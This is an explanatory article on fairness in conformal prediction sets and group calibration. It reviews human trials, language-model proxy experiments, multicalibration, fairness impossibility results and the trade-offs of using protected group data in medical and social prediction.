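Prediction sets can have equal coverage across groups named in advance, which *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) calls a "pragmatic compromise". In *With Malice Towards None*, Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019) proposed setting a separate threshold for each group from the scores of that group's held-out cases. With a 90% target, n held-out cases and no tied scores, a group's coverage is between 90% and 90% plus 1/(n + 1), or at most 91% with 99 cases. The threshold is the score at a particular rank, and with eight or fewer cases that rank is greater than the number of scores, so the set has to include every possible answer.

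They tested the method on survey records of 15,656 Americans, predicting how much medical care each person used. Widths are on a logarithmic scale.

| Method | Coverage, non-White | Coverage, White | Average width, non-White | Average width, White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, same width for everyone | 92.0% | 87.1% | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| A separate threshold for each group | 90.4% | 90.2% | 2.74 | 3.15 |
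| One threshold, width varies with the person's features | 90.5% | 89.4% | 2.53 | 3.08 |

Separate thresholds for each group equalised coverage by widening the intervals for White people, so the harder-to-predict group need not be the disadvantaged one. The last row shows that a model that better estimates each person's uncertainty can remove most of the coverage gap without group thresholds.

Romano and colleagues anticipated the objection that unequal interval widths are themselves unfair. They replied that a wider interval shows decision-makers that the model's predictions are less certain for that group, which may prompt them to collect more data or better measurements. But their method requires knowing each person's group, which the law sometimes bars decision-makers from using.

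*Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) requires equal coverage among people from different groups who have the same outcome. It finds that this requirement is generally incompatible with equal coverage for whole groups.

### Three trials with human decision-makers

Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether equal coverage leads to equally good decisions. They recruited 600 people online for three preregistered randomised trials. The tasks were to name a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, to name a person's occupation from a short biography, and to identify the emotion in an actor's voice. The groups compared were made up of the people in the photographs, biographies and recordings, not the participants.

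Each task had four groups of 50 participants. One group worked without help, one saw ordinary sets built with one threshold, one saw equal-coverage sets, and one saw sets built by a method that minimises errors for a chosen average size. Each participant answered 50 questions, giving 30,000 responses in all. Participants with sets also saw the stated coverage and could choose an answer outside the set.

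The researchers measured each group's benefit as an odds ratio, the odds of a correct answer with the sets divided by the odds without them. If people are right 60% of the time unaided, an odds ratio of 1.37 means they are right 67% of the time with the sets, and an odds ratio of 0.91 means 58%. The last two columns show the odds ratio of the group that benefited most divided by that of the group that benefited least, so 1 means equal benefit.

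| Task | Coverage gap, ordinary sets | Coverage gap, equal-coverage sets | Gap in average set size, ordinary | Gap in average set size, equal-coverage | Ratio of benefits, ordinary | Ratio of benefits, equal-coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by age | 11.4 points | 2.6 points | 0.75 | 3.16 | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Biographies, by gender | 2.7 points | 0.0 points | 0.03 | 0.43 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
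| Voices, by gender | 3.9 points | 0.6 points | 0.07 | 0.71 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

In all three trials, equal-coverage sets distributed the benefit less equally than ordinary sets did. The odds ratio for photographs of older people fell from 1.08 to 0.91. For male voices it fell from 1.36 to 1.12, and for female voices it rose from 1.34 to 1.43.

Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to the size of the sets. With the same model and score, the only way to raise a group's coverage is to add answers to its sets. In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the sets for the photographs and reported set sizes by group.

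| | Coverage | Average set size | Sets with a single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people, ordinary sets | 95.3% | 2.17 | 50% |
| Younger people, equal-coverage sets | 92.0% | 1.62 | 67% |
| Older people, ordinary sets | 84.6% | 2.91 | 19% |
| Older people, equal-coverage sets | 89.0% | 4.31 | 0% |

When a set contains a single answer, the participant can simply choose it, but a set of four leaves them most of the decision. Equal coverage increased the number of single answers for the younger group and eliminated them for the older group. A system that refers every case with more than one answer to a human reviewer would therefore have referred all the photographs of older people.

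### Weighing the trial evidence

The individual results are less certain than the overall pattern. The apparent harm to older people was not statistically significant, and neither was the benefit for male voices with equal-coverage sets. Only about 6.5% of the test photographs showed older people, which gave roughly 160 answers for each type of set. The significance tests also compare each group's result with that of unaided participants, not one group with another. Cresswell and colleagues call the largest ratio a descriptive statistic and do not test whether 1.51 differs from 1.26.

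The largest ratio would exceed 1 even if every group benefited equally, because chance always puts some group ahead. A rough calculation from the number of answers, treating them as independent, suggests that chance alone would typically produce a ratio of nearly 1.4 with the four age groups and about 1.1 with two groups. The ratios for ordinary sets are all close to or below these values, so the trials do not establish that ordinary sets benefit groups unequally. The equal-coverage ratios of 1.33 and 1.28 are harder to explain by chance. Equal-coverage sets also had the larger ratio in all three trials, which would happen one time in eight if the two kinds of set were equally fair.

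The explanation based on set size has a counterexample. For the biographies, the sets that minimise errors for a chosen average size were almost the same size for women and men, with a gap of 0.01. Yet the odds ratios were 1.91 and 1.42, a ratio of 1.34, as unequal as with equal coverage. Across tasks and methods, differences in benefit rose with differences in set size and not with differences in coverage, but this correlation is based on nine data points.

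The participants were not professionals, and more than half were in their twenties. They saw the right answer after every question, which a radiologist or recruiter rarely does. The trials tested only choices from a list, so they do not show whether wider numerical intervals lead to worse decisions.

### Language models in place of participants

Human trials are expensive, so Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with language models as the decision-makers. They used mostly small models from the GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 families, which are well behind current systems. The 60,000 answers about biographies cost $0.82, whereas the earlier study paid its participants about £1,500. They also added a task in which the models predicted which of ten income brackets a person falls in, with groups defined by race. The table gives the ratio of benefits between the groups that gained most and least.

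| Task | People, ordinary | People, equal-coverage | Models, ordinary | Models, equal-coverage | Models, label-clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1.26 | 1.51 | 1.09 | 1.38 | 1.14 |
| Biographies | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| Voices | 1.01 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 1.79 | 1.12 |
| Income | not tested | not tested | 1.19 | 1.18 | 1.07 |

The models reproduced the order of the human results on all three shared tasks, but not the sizes. This agreement is weaker support than it looks because the analysis adjusts for how often a model chose an answer from the set. Without that adjustment, the order for biographies reverses (1.27 for ordinary sets and 1.10 for equal-coverage sets). Liu and colleagues say they added the adjustment partly so that the results would reflect the human pattern. On the income task, which had no human result to match, the two kinds of set were about equal.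 Noise also affected the photograph results. When the researchers resampled the models' answers 1,000 times, the ratio for ordinary sets averaged 1.23 instead of 1.09.

Some of the models were also poor substitutes for people. Without prediction sets, the voice model chose the right emotion out of eight 21% of the time, and the income model chose the right bracket out of ten 15% of the time. A model this inaccurate can do little more than guess from the set. Random guesses from sets of two with 90% coverage would be right 45% of the time, close to the 44% the voice model achieved with ordinary sets averaging 1.9 answers. Shorter sets help such a model almost automatically, because it has fewer answers to guess from, but a person who can recognise the emotion depends on them less.

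The study reports accuracy with and without sets, which allows a direct test of amplification. The table shows the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups in percentage points.

| Task | No sets | Ordinary | Equal-coverage | Label-clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 18.0 | 16.3 | 21.7 | 14.5 |
| Biographies | 2.9 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Voices | 0.7 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 1.3 |
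| Income | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

Equal-coverage sets clearly widened the gap for photographs and voices. They narrowed it on the income task, but only by removing nearly all the benefit of prediction sets. The equal-coverage sets for that task included an average of 7.2 of the ten income brackets. Accuracy was 14.7% unaided, 14.9% with equal-coverage sets and 20.4% with ordinary sets.

### Clustering answers instead of people

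The last column in both tables is for label-clustered sets, which Liu and colleagues recommend. The developer sorts the possible answers, such as occupations, into clusters with similar scores and finds a threshold for each cluster. The thresholds are the same for every group of people, so the method does not require data on anyone's age or race. It guarantees coverage for each cluster of answers but not for each group of people.

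To explain why this can make set sizes more equal, they prove that the gap in average size between two groups is never more than the sum of three parts:

| Part of the bound | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Spread within clusters | The largest difference in average set size between answers in the same cluster |
| Spread between clusters | The difference in average set size between the clusters with the longest and shortest sets |
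| Gap for the same answer | The difference between the two groups in set size when the true answer is the same, averaged over answers |

Ordinary conformal prediction puts every answer in one cluster, so there is no spread between clusters. But easy and hard answers then share a threshold, so the spread within the cluster can be large. Giving each answer its own cluster has the opposite effect, and it leaves so few held-out cases per threshold that set sizes become erratic. In tests on biographies and voices, two clusters gave the smallest gap in prediction set size between women and men.

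The bound is only an upper limit, so reducing one part of it does not necessarily reduce the actual gap. Label clustering roughly halved the size gap for photographs, from 0.74 to 0.36, but slightly increased it for income. It distributed the benefit more equally than ordinary sets did for biographies and income, but slightly less equally for photographs and voices. The evidence that it is fairer than equal-coverage sets is stronger than the evidence that it is fairer than ordinary sets, and no human trial has tested label clustering.

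### Equal coverage or equal set size

Cresswell and colleagues recommend aiming for equal set sizes, or equal shares of single-answer sets, instead of equal coverage. They regard coverage as a property of the procedure and the accuracy of decisions as the outcome that matters. Their trials support their criticism of equal coverage better than they support this recommendation, because none of the methods they tested was designed to equalise set sizes.

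Equal coverage protects people from false reassurance. If a doctor rules out every condition that is not on the list, coverage of 92% for the majority and 82% for the minority means that the doctor wrongly rules out the true condition for 8% of majority patients and 18% of minority patients. Equal coverage removes that difference, but it makes the lists longer and less helpful for the group whose conditions the model predicts less accurately.

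Making sets equal in size gives up that protection. One method in the language-model study limits the size of each set, and for photographs it produced sets of about 3.5 answers for every age group. Coverage still differed by 9 points between groups, and no set contained just one answer. Equal sizes also did not ensure equal benefit. On the income task, the same method had a size gap of only 0.01, but its ratio of benefits was 1.20, about the same as for ordinary sets. Small sets can also reflect overconfidence, as with the German employment models that left out the true answer more often for non-German women.

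The better choice depends on what happens to answers outside the set. If software deletes them, nobody can recover a missing true answer, and unequal coverage causes unequal errors. If a person sees every option and treats the set as a hint, as in the trials, the set's length matters more. A developer could also keep ordinary sets and tell users the coverage for each group, 92% or 82% in the example. This would correct the false assurance without lengthening anyone's set, though the minority's sets would still miss the true answer more often. Neither study tested this approach, and with 200 held-out cases from the minority, the 82% estimate would have a margin of error of about 5 points.

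Averages over a whole group can mislead under either standard. Suppose that women's biographies get sets averaging 1.2 answers in easy occupations and 3.2 in hard ones, while men's get 1.0 and 3.0. If 80% of the women but only 20% of the men are in easy occupations, the overall averages are 1.6 for women and 2.6 for men. Women have larger sets in both kinds of occupation, but a developer who equalised the overall averages would enlarge theirs further or shrink the men's.

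Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tilted Mondrian*, also found large hidden gaps in coverage. After they equalised coverage between women and men in a set of biographies, it still differed by up to 16.1 points within a single occupation. Their method shifts the scores for each combination of gender and occupation before setting the group thresholds, which reduced the worst gap to 9.0 points. Average set size rose by only 0.01, and no combination that started with the higher coverage lost more than about 1 point. On a time-use survey, where the worst gap was only 1.0 point, the adjustment increased it to 1.3.

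## Measuring and correcting miscalibration group by group

Developers can correct probabilities separately for each group, much as they can set a separate threshold for each group's prediction sets. They first have to measure how far off each group's probabilities are. Measuring this is hardest for small groups, because the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), makes them look miscalibrated even when every probability is right.

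### Why small groups look worse calibrated

Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 people a probability very close to 50%. An analyst sorts them into ten bins of ten to compute the ECE. Only about a quarter of such bins will contain exactly five people with the outcome. In the rest, chance alone creates a gap between the stated and observed rates. Gaps in opposite directions don't cancel, because ECE uses absolute values, so the expected ECE is about 0.12. With 10,000 people, each bin holds 1,000 and the expected ECE is about 0.013. The model would therefore appear nine times worse calibrated for a minority of 100 than for a majority of 10,000, even though its probabilities are correct for both groups.

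For a bin of m people with a true rate of p, the expected gap is roughly

0.8 × √(p(1 − p) / m)

so halving the false error takes four times as many people. Using a single bin for the 100 people would cut it to 0.04, but real errors at high and low scores could then cancel.

An analyst can estimate the false error by drawing simulated outcomes from the model's own probabilities, computing the ECE, and repeating this many times. For the group of 100, most results would fall between 0.06 and 0.18, so a measured ECE of 0.15 would not be evidence of miscalibration.

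Another option is to use measures that group size does not bias. Parikh and colleagues compare each group's average prediction with its average outcome, keeping the sign of the difference. They also report a calibration slope, b, from the fitted line

logit(actual rate) = a + b × logit(score)

where logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)), as before. A slope of 1 means the scores are spread out by the right amount. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, and one above 1 means they are too cautious. These estimates are still noisy for a small group, but chance does not push the average difference in one direction, as it does with ECE.

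### What an audit can miss

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit procedure on synthetic records for 16 diseases, with patients grouped in 18 ways, such as by income, insurance and race. Across 1,248 combinations of disease and group, the average ECE was 0.069. The average error in each group's worst bin was 0.341, about five times as large. The groupings with the worst calibration also partly differed between the two measures.

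Roy and colleagues conclude that part of the probability range can be badly wrong even where the average looks acceptable. This would matter for a score that predicts death in hospital, because doctors use the number when they discuss care with families. But chance inflates the gap in the worst bin even more than the average gap. If a bin contains a single patient with a score of 0.60, its gap must be 0.40 or 0.60, however good the model is. The median group had 308 test patients, and at that size chance alone would produce an ECE of roughly 0.05 to 0.07. Part of both the average and the worst-bin gap is therefore probably noise. Auditors who report a worst bin should also say how many people were in it.

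A result that shows no problem can be just as misleading. In the same data, the gap in error rates between age groups averaged 0.11 and was not statistically significant for any disease. But the smallest age group had so few patients that the test could reliably detect only gaps above 0.33. For 12 of the 15 groupings that Roy and colleagues tested, the observed gap was too small for the test to detect reliably. They recommend reporting the smallest gap the test can reliably detect next to every result.

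Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, treat every fairness measure as an estimate with its own margin of error. Their procedure draws a new dataset from the original with replacement and splits it into training and validation parts. It then resamples the training part, refits the model and measures fairness on the validation part. Repeating this many times shows how often the process would produce a model that exceeds a chosen limit on unfairness. They argue that corrections applied to a finished model hide some of this risk, because they don't show how much the model would have changed with different data. An outside auditor usually can't retrain the model, but can resample the test cases to get an interval for the existing model's fairness.

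### Errors in groups that nobody named

An audit by race, sex and age will miss an error that affects, for example, patients with no recent blood tests. The pockets described in the first section are a way to search for such errors. Modenesi and colleagues train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the outcome without using race or sex. Two patients count as similar if many of the trees sort them into the same final branch. The researchers group similar patients into pockets, then use a separate sample to compare each pocket's average prediction with its average outcome. Their intervals account for the number of pockets tested, because testing many pockets would otherwise produce false alarms.

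On the synthetic health-cost data, the score's errors cancelled out overall. But it predicted 0.78 too few chronic conditions for a third of patient-years, mostly those of people with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions. It predicted 0.19 to 0.72 too many in the four healthier groups.

The researchers also examined APACHE IVa, a score that intensive care units use to compare their actual death rates with expected ones. The last column of the table shows what would happen if a hospital multiplied every prediction by 8.1/11.0 to correct the overall average.

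| Patients | Predicted deaths | Observed deaths | Predicted deaths after one overall correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11.0% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Low-risk pocket (half of all stays) | 5.4% | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| Moderate-risk pocket | 5.7% | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| Mostly ventilated pocket | 21.2% | 16.9% | 15.6% |

The correction would leave the low-risk predictions well above the observed rate and push the moderate-risk ones below it, although the sample is too small to be sure of the moderate-risk error. The evidence for the original error is strongest in the low-risk group. The evidence of error for ventilated patients would not pass the stricter test that Modenesi and colleagues suggest for patients clustered in hospitals. They also ran this part of the analysis after using the test data for other questions.

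The search needs a lot of data. Each group in a pocket must have at least 100 test cases and, for yes-or-no outcomes, at least ten expected events. The researchers could not compare Hispanic and White patients because most of the Hispanic patients were in about four hospitals. In simulations, the method was also poor at finding errors tied to a feature that did not predict the outcome, and grouping cases by the model's own past errors worked better for these.

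### Temperature and Platt scaling

Once a developer knows that a model is miscalibrated, the simplest repair is a formula that converts each score into a better one. The developer takes cases with known outcomes that the model did not train on, finds the numbers in the formula that minimise cross-entropy on those cases, and applies the formula to every later score. Temperature scaling uses one number, T:

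logit(new score) = logit(old score) / T

With T = 2, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.10 becomes 0.25. A score of 0.50 stays the same whatever T is, so this method can make scores less extreme but can't fix a model that overstates risk at every level. Platt scaling adds a second number that can move all the scores up or down:

logit(new score) = α × logit(old score) + β

Neither formula helps if it is fitted to everyone at once and the groups' errors cancel. In the first section's example of 1,000 people, a single formula would leave everyone's score at 0.30, while fitting Platt scaling to each group separately would give the correct scores of 0.20 and 0.70.

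Fitting a separate correction formula for each group requires enough cases from each one. If 30% of a group have the outcome and the developer has 50 cases from that group, the corrected score could be anywhere from about 0.19 to 0.44. With 1,000 cases, the range narrows to between 0.27 and 0.33. For a small group with a modest calibration error, a separate formula could easily make the scores worse.

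Roy and colleagues grouped patients by type of insurance and tried Platt scaling on each group separately, then added a decision threshold for each group. They ran each method 48 times, on three synthetic populations for each disease. The error gap is the largest difference between any two groups in either the share of sick patients flagged or the share of healthy patients flagged.

| | No correction | Separate Platt scaling | Separate Platt scaling and thresholds |
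|---|---|---|---|
| Average ECE within groups | 0.064 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Runs in which ECE improved | | 33 of 48 | 33 of 48 |
| Error gap | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Runs in which the error gap improved | | 19 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

Platt scaling slightly improved calibration but narrowed the error gap in fewer than half of the runs. It changes which patients fall above the threshold, but nothing in its formula ensures that this makes error rates more equal. The separate thresholds narrowed the gap in every run because the researchers chose them for that purpose. The exact figures depend on how Roy and colleagues generated the patients, but the results show that better calibration for each group is not evidence of more equal error rates.

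### Multicalibration

Separate formulas work for a few groups that don't overlap, but everyone belongs to several groups at once. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 to handle this overlap. Modenesi and colleagues summarise its aim as calibration in every subgroup that a chosen family of rules can identify, such as "women", "people over 60" and "people with diabetes".

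In its basic form, the algorithm goes through every group and, within it, every score level. Where the observed rate differs from the average score by more than a set tolerance, it corrects everyone in that group at that level:

new score = old score + (observed rate − average score)

The algorithm then starts again, because correcting one group can worsen the calibration of another, and stops when every group passes the check. In the example below, each of the four columns has the same number of people, and the algorithm checks only four groups: men, women, younger people and older people.

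| | Younger men | Older men | Younger women | Older women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Starting score | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After correcting men and women | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After correcting younger and older people at each score level | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The final scores are right for all four combinations of age and sex, even though the algorithm never checked older women as a group. It won't always correct the scores for such combinations. If the true rates were 20%, 40%, 40% and 20%, each of the four groups it checks (younger people, older people, women and men) would have a rate of 30%, and the algorithm would leave all the scores at 0.30.

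The process must end, because every correction makes the scores more accurate. Correcting an average error of d among a share w of the population lowers the mean squared error by w × d². If the algorithm ignores errors below 5 percentage points and cells with fewer than 1% of people, each correction lowers the mean squared error by at least 0.000025. A model that starts with a mean squared error of 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time, therefore needs at most 10,000 corrections.

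The amount of data is usually a tighter limit than computing time. Estimating a rate near 30% to within 5 points takes about 320 people. With ten score levels, each group needs 3,200 people, even if they are spread evenly over the levels. If the smallest group makes up 2% of the population, the dataset needs 160,000 records. Twenty groups with ten levels each also require 200 checks, and a perfectly calibrated model would fail about ten of them by chance at the usual 5% significance level. Unless the developer uses a stricter test or fresh data, the algorithm will adjust predictions to fix errors that don't exist.

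### What recalibration cannot repair

| Fault | What recalibration does | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The model ranks people badly | Temperature and Platt scaling keep the order within each group | A better model or more informative inputs |
| The recorded outcomes are biased | It fits the scores to the biased records | An independent measurement of the outcome |
| The data lack an important fact about each person | It gives people who look alike on record their average rate | A measurement of that fact |
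| The system doesn't know who belongs to which group | It can't tell which correction to apply | Group data, or other features that explain the error |

Because of the first fault, recalibration in the African languages greatly reduced ECE but added no answers that met the English standard. Multicalibration can improve ranking, as it did for the women in the example, who all started with the same score. But it can only distinguish people using facts already recorded about them.

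Recalibrating against biased records can do harm. In the earlier example of missed diagnoses, it would create a gap between two equally ill groups. Modenesi and colleagues could expose the fault in the health-cost score only because they could compare it with a count of chronic conditions.

A correction can also go out of date if an outcome becomes more or less common in a group after the developer fits the formula. The scores will then need a further adjustment for the new rate.

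### Calibration and equal scores

Perfect calibration within each group can still leave differences that many people consider unfair. Among people who turn out to be healthy, one group may have a higher average score than another, so more of its members may face needless treatment or a refusal. Among people who turn out to be ill, one group may have a lower average score, so more of its members may go untreated. In 2016, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that when the outcome is more common in one group, a score calibrated within each group can avoid both differences only if it predicts perfectly.

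The reason is short. Let π be the share of a group with the outcome, u the average score of those people, and v the average score of the rest of the group. If the scores are calibrated within the group, their average must equal π:

π × u + (1 − π) × v = π

This rearranges to

v / (1 − u) = π / (1 − π)

If u and v are the same in two groups, the left side is the same, so π must be the same too. The only exception is a perfect score, with u = 1 and v = 0, which makes the left side zero divided by zero.

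The formula also requires v to be about 2.1 times as large as 1 − u in a group where 68% have the outcome, and about 0.47 times as large in a group where 32% have it. A developer may therefore be able to equalise u or v between the groups, but not both. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* credits Pleiss and colleagues with working out this trade-off in 2017 for scores that are exactly calibrated within groups.

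### How much unfairness there is to divide

Real scores are never exactly calibrated or exactly balanced, so the theorem does not say how far a particular model must fall short. The accounting identity does, for any yes-or-no outcome, provided the scores are calibrated overall:

imbalance + miscalibration within groups = mean squared error × [P(B | outcome) − P(B | no outcome)]

Imbalance is the difference in average score between people in groups A and B who have the same outcome. Miscalibration, as in the first section, is the difference in outcome rates between the two groups at the same score. Both are weighted averages that give more weight to differences where both groups have many people. The right side, which the paper calls the total unfairness budget, is larger when the model is less accurate and when the outcome is more concentrated in one group.

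Suppose groups A and B each have 500 people, and a disease affects 32% of A and 68% of B. Two models give everyone a score of either 0.20 or 0.80. The first is calibrated within each group. The second uses only a test that is right for 80% of sick people and 80% of healthy people in both groups.

| | First model, group A | First model, group B | Second model, group A | Second model, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
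| Average score of sick people | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Average score of healthy people | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Share sick at a score of 0.80 | 80% | 80% | 65% | 89% |
| Share sick at a score of 0.20 | 20% | 20% | 11% | 35% |

Both models have a mean squared error of 0.16. Group B contains 68% of the people with the disease and 32% of those without it, a difference of 0.36, so the budget for both models is 0.16 × 0.36 = 0.0576. All of it is imbalance in the first model and miscalibration in the second, so switching between them changes the type of unfairness but not the total. A test that was right for 90% of both sick and healthy people would reduce the budget to 0.09 × 0.36 = 0.0324.

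The paper's experiments on the COMPAS data fit this account. Adding inputs made predictions more accurate and reduced total unfairness. Standard fairness methods reduced one kind of unfairness but tended to increase the other, and total unfairness grew because the predictions became less accurate.

A small total doesn't prove that a model is fair, because differences that favour A can cancel differences that favour B. The link with accuracy is weaker for numerical outcomes. In the paper's example, a rough two-level prediction is both calibrated and balanced, even though the groups' average outcomes differ.

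The identity also doesn't establish which kind of unfairness is worse. If a clinic treats everyone whose predicted risk is above 75%, the second model will lead it to treat people in A whose actual risk is 65%. Calibration within groups therefore seems the better standard when the threshold is set by weighing the harms of each kind of error. A sepsis alarm is different because staff respond to the alarm, not the number. Roy and colleagues recommend comparing the share of cases such an alarm misses in each group. Setting a separate threshold for each group can make these rates more equal while leaving the scores calibrated, but it means treating people with the same risk differently.

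### Side effects of training for fairness

Developers can also try to make a model fairer during training, but this can damage its uncertainty estimates. Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, compared ordinary training with two fairness methods on three tasks. One method used equal numbers of images from each group. The other, group DRO, gave more weight to the group with the highest loss. The researchers then discarded the most uncertain predictions and checked whether the gap in performance between groups narrowed, as it should if the model is more uncertain where it makes more mistakes.

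| Task | Groups | After balancing the data | After group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying skin lesions | Under 60; 60 and over | Smaller gap at first, but discarding uncertain cases widened it | Large gap at first; mixed results after discarding |
| Outlining brain tumours | Large and small tumours | Smaller gap at first for the whole tumour, but discarding uncertain areas widened it | About the same as ordinary training |
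| Predicting Alzheimer's test scores | Under 70; 70 and over | Slightly smaller gap at first, but discarding uncertain cases widened it | Smallest gap and lowest error; discarding narrowed the gap |

Balancing the data made the groups' results more equal at first but made the uncertainty estimates less useful for finding the remaining errors. It also lowered accuracy for both age groups in the skin task and raised the error for both in the Alzheimer's task. The loss of data may be one cause, since balancing the groups cut the training set from 198 scans to 60 for brain tumours and from 603 to 326 for Alzheimer's disease. The researchers did not test an unbalanced set of the same reduced size, so they can't separate the effect of balance from that of having fewer images.

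Another approach is to remove all information about group membership from the features a network learns. Parikh and colleagues tested this on the task of predicting who has a high income from US census records. They first removed half of the high-earning women, which left a high-income rate of 6% among women and 31% among men. The calibration slope for women, ideally 1, was 0.96 with ordinary training and 0.06 with training that forced the learned features to have the same distribution in both groups.

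A slope that low means the scores barely help identify which women have high incomes. The odds implied by a score of 0.80 are 16 times those implied by 0.20, but the actual odds would differ by a factor of only 1.2. On average, the model overstated women's chance of a high income by 12 percentage points. Platt scaling could correct that average and the slope, but only by giving nearly all women the same score.

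This was the most extreme result, and it came from artificially enlarging the difference between the groups and using the method's strongest setting. In the other four datasets of this kind, the slope for the group with the lower outcome rate fell to between 0.43 and 0.52. A milder version of the method, which aligns the features only among people with the same outcome, restored the slopes. But it still overstated women's chance of a high income by 8 points, compared with 1 point after ordinary training.

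Checking only how well a model ranks patients can miss differences in calibration between groups. When Parikh and colleagues trained a chest X-ray model to hide patients' sex, its AUROC for fluid in the lungs fell only from 0.84 to 0.83, but the difference between women and men in average calibration error rose from 1 percentage point to 10.

### Using protected data

An audit requires the group membership of the people in the test sample, which researchers can collect through a voluntary survey. Platt scaling and thresholds fitted separately for each group require it for every person the system scores, as does multicalibration if any of its groups are defined by race or sex. Roy and colleagues say that separate thresholds therefore require explicit legal, ethical and clinical oversight.

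The main objection to correcting scores by group is that two people with otherwise identical records will get different scores because of their race or sex. A correction can also be wrong, as when kidney formulas overestimated Black patients' kidney function and delayed their placement on transplant lists. Modenesi and colleagues point out that race as recorded is a social category, so a calibration gap shows how errors differ between the recorded groups, but not why.

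However, refusing to use group data leaves the error in place, which is 40 points for group B in the example of 1,000 people. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* adds that a decision-maker who can see group membership has a reason to adjust a miscalibrated score informally. Such an adjustment is harder to check than a published formula.

Guessing people's groups from names or addresses is a risky compromise. Suppose a system guesses correctly for 90% of each group in the example, with errors unrelated to the outcome. It would label 260 people as B, of whom 80 are really from A, and 55% of the 260 would have the outcome. Calibrating the guessed groups would give those 80 people a score of 0.55, which is further from their true rate of 20% than the original 0.30. The 20 members of B whom the system mistook for A would get 0.21, although their true rate is 70%.

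Developers can sometimes avoid using protected data by correcting errors pocket by pocket, since assigning a new patient to a pocket requires only the patient's medical features. This corrects the part of a gap that arises because a group is concentrated where the model errs for everyone, but not any gap between groups within a pocket. In the sickest of the five pockets, for example, the health-cost score understated Black patients' illness relative to White patients' by 0.61 chronic conditions. Extra measurements can also help, but not always for every group. The additional tests in the full PREVENT equation, which doesn't use race, improved its calibration for Asian adults but worsened it for White adults.
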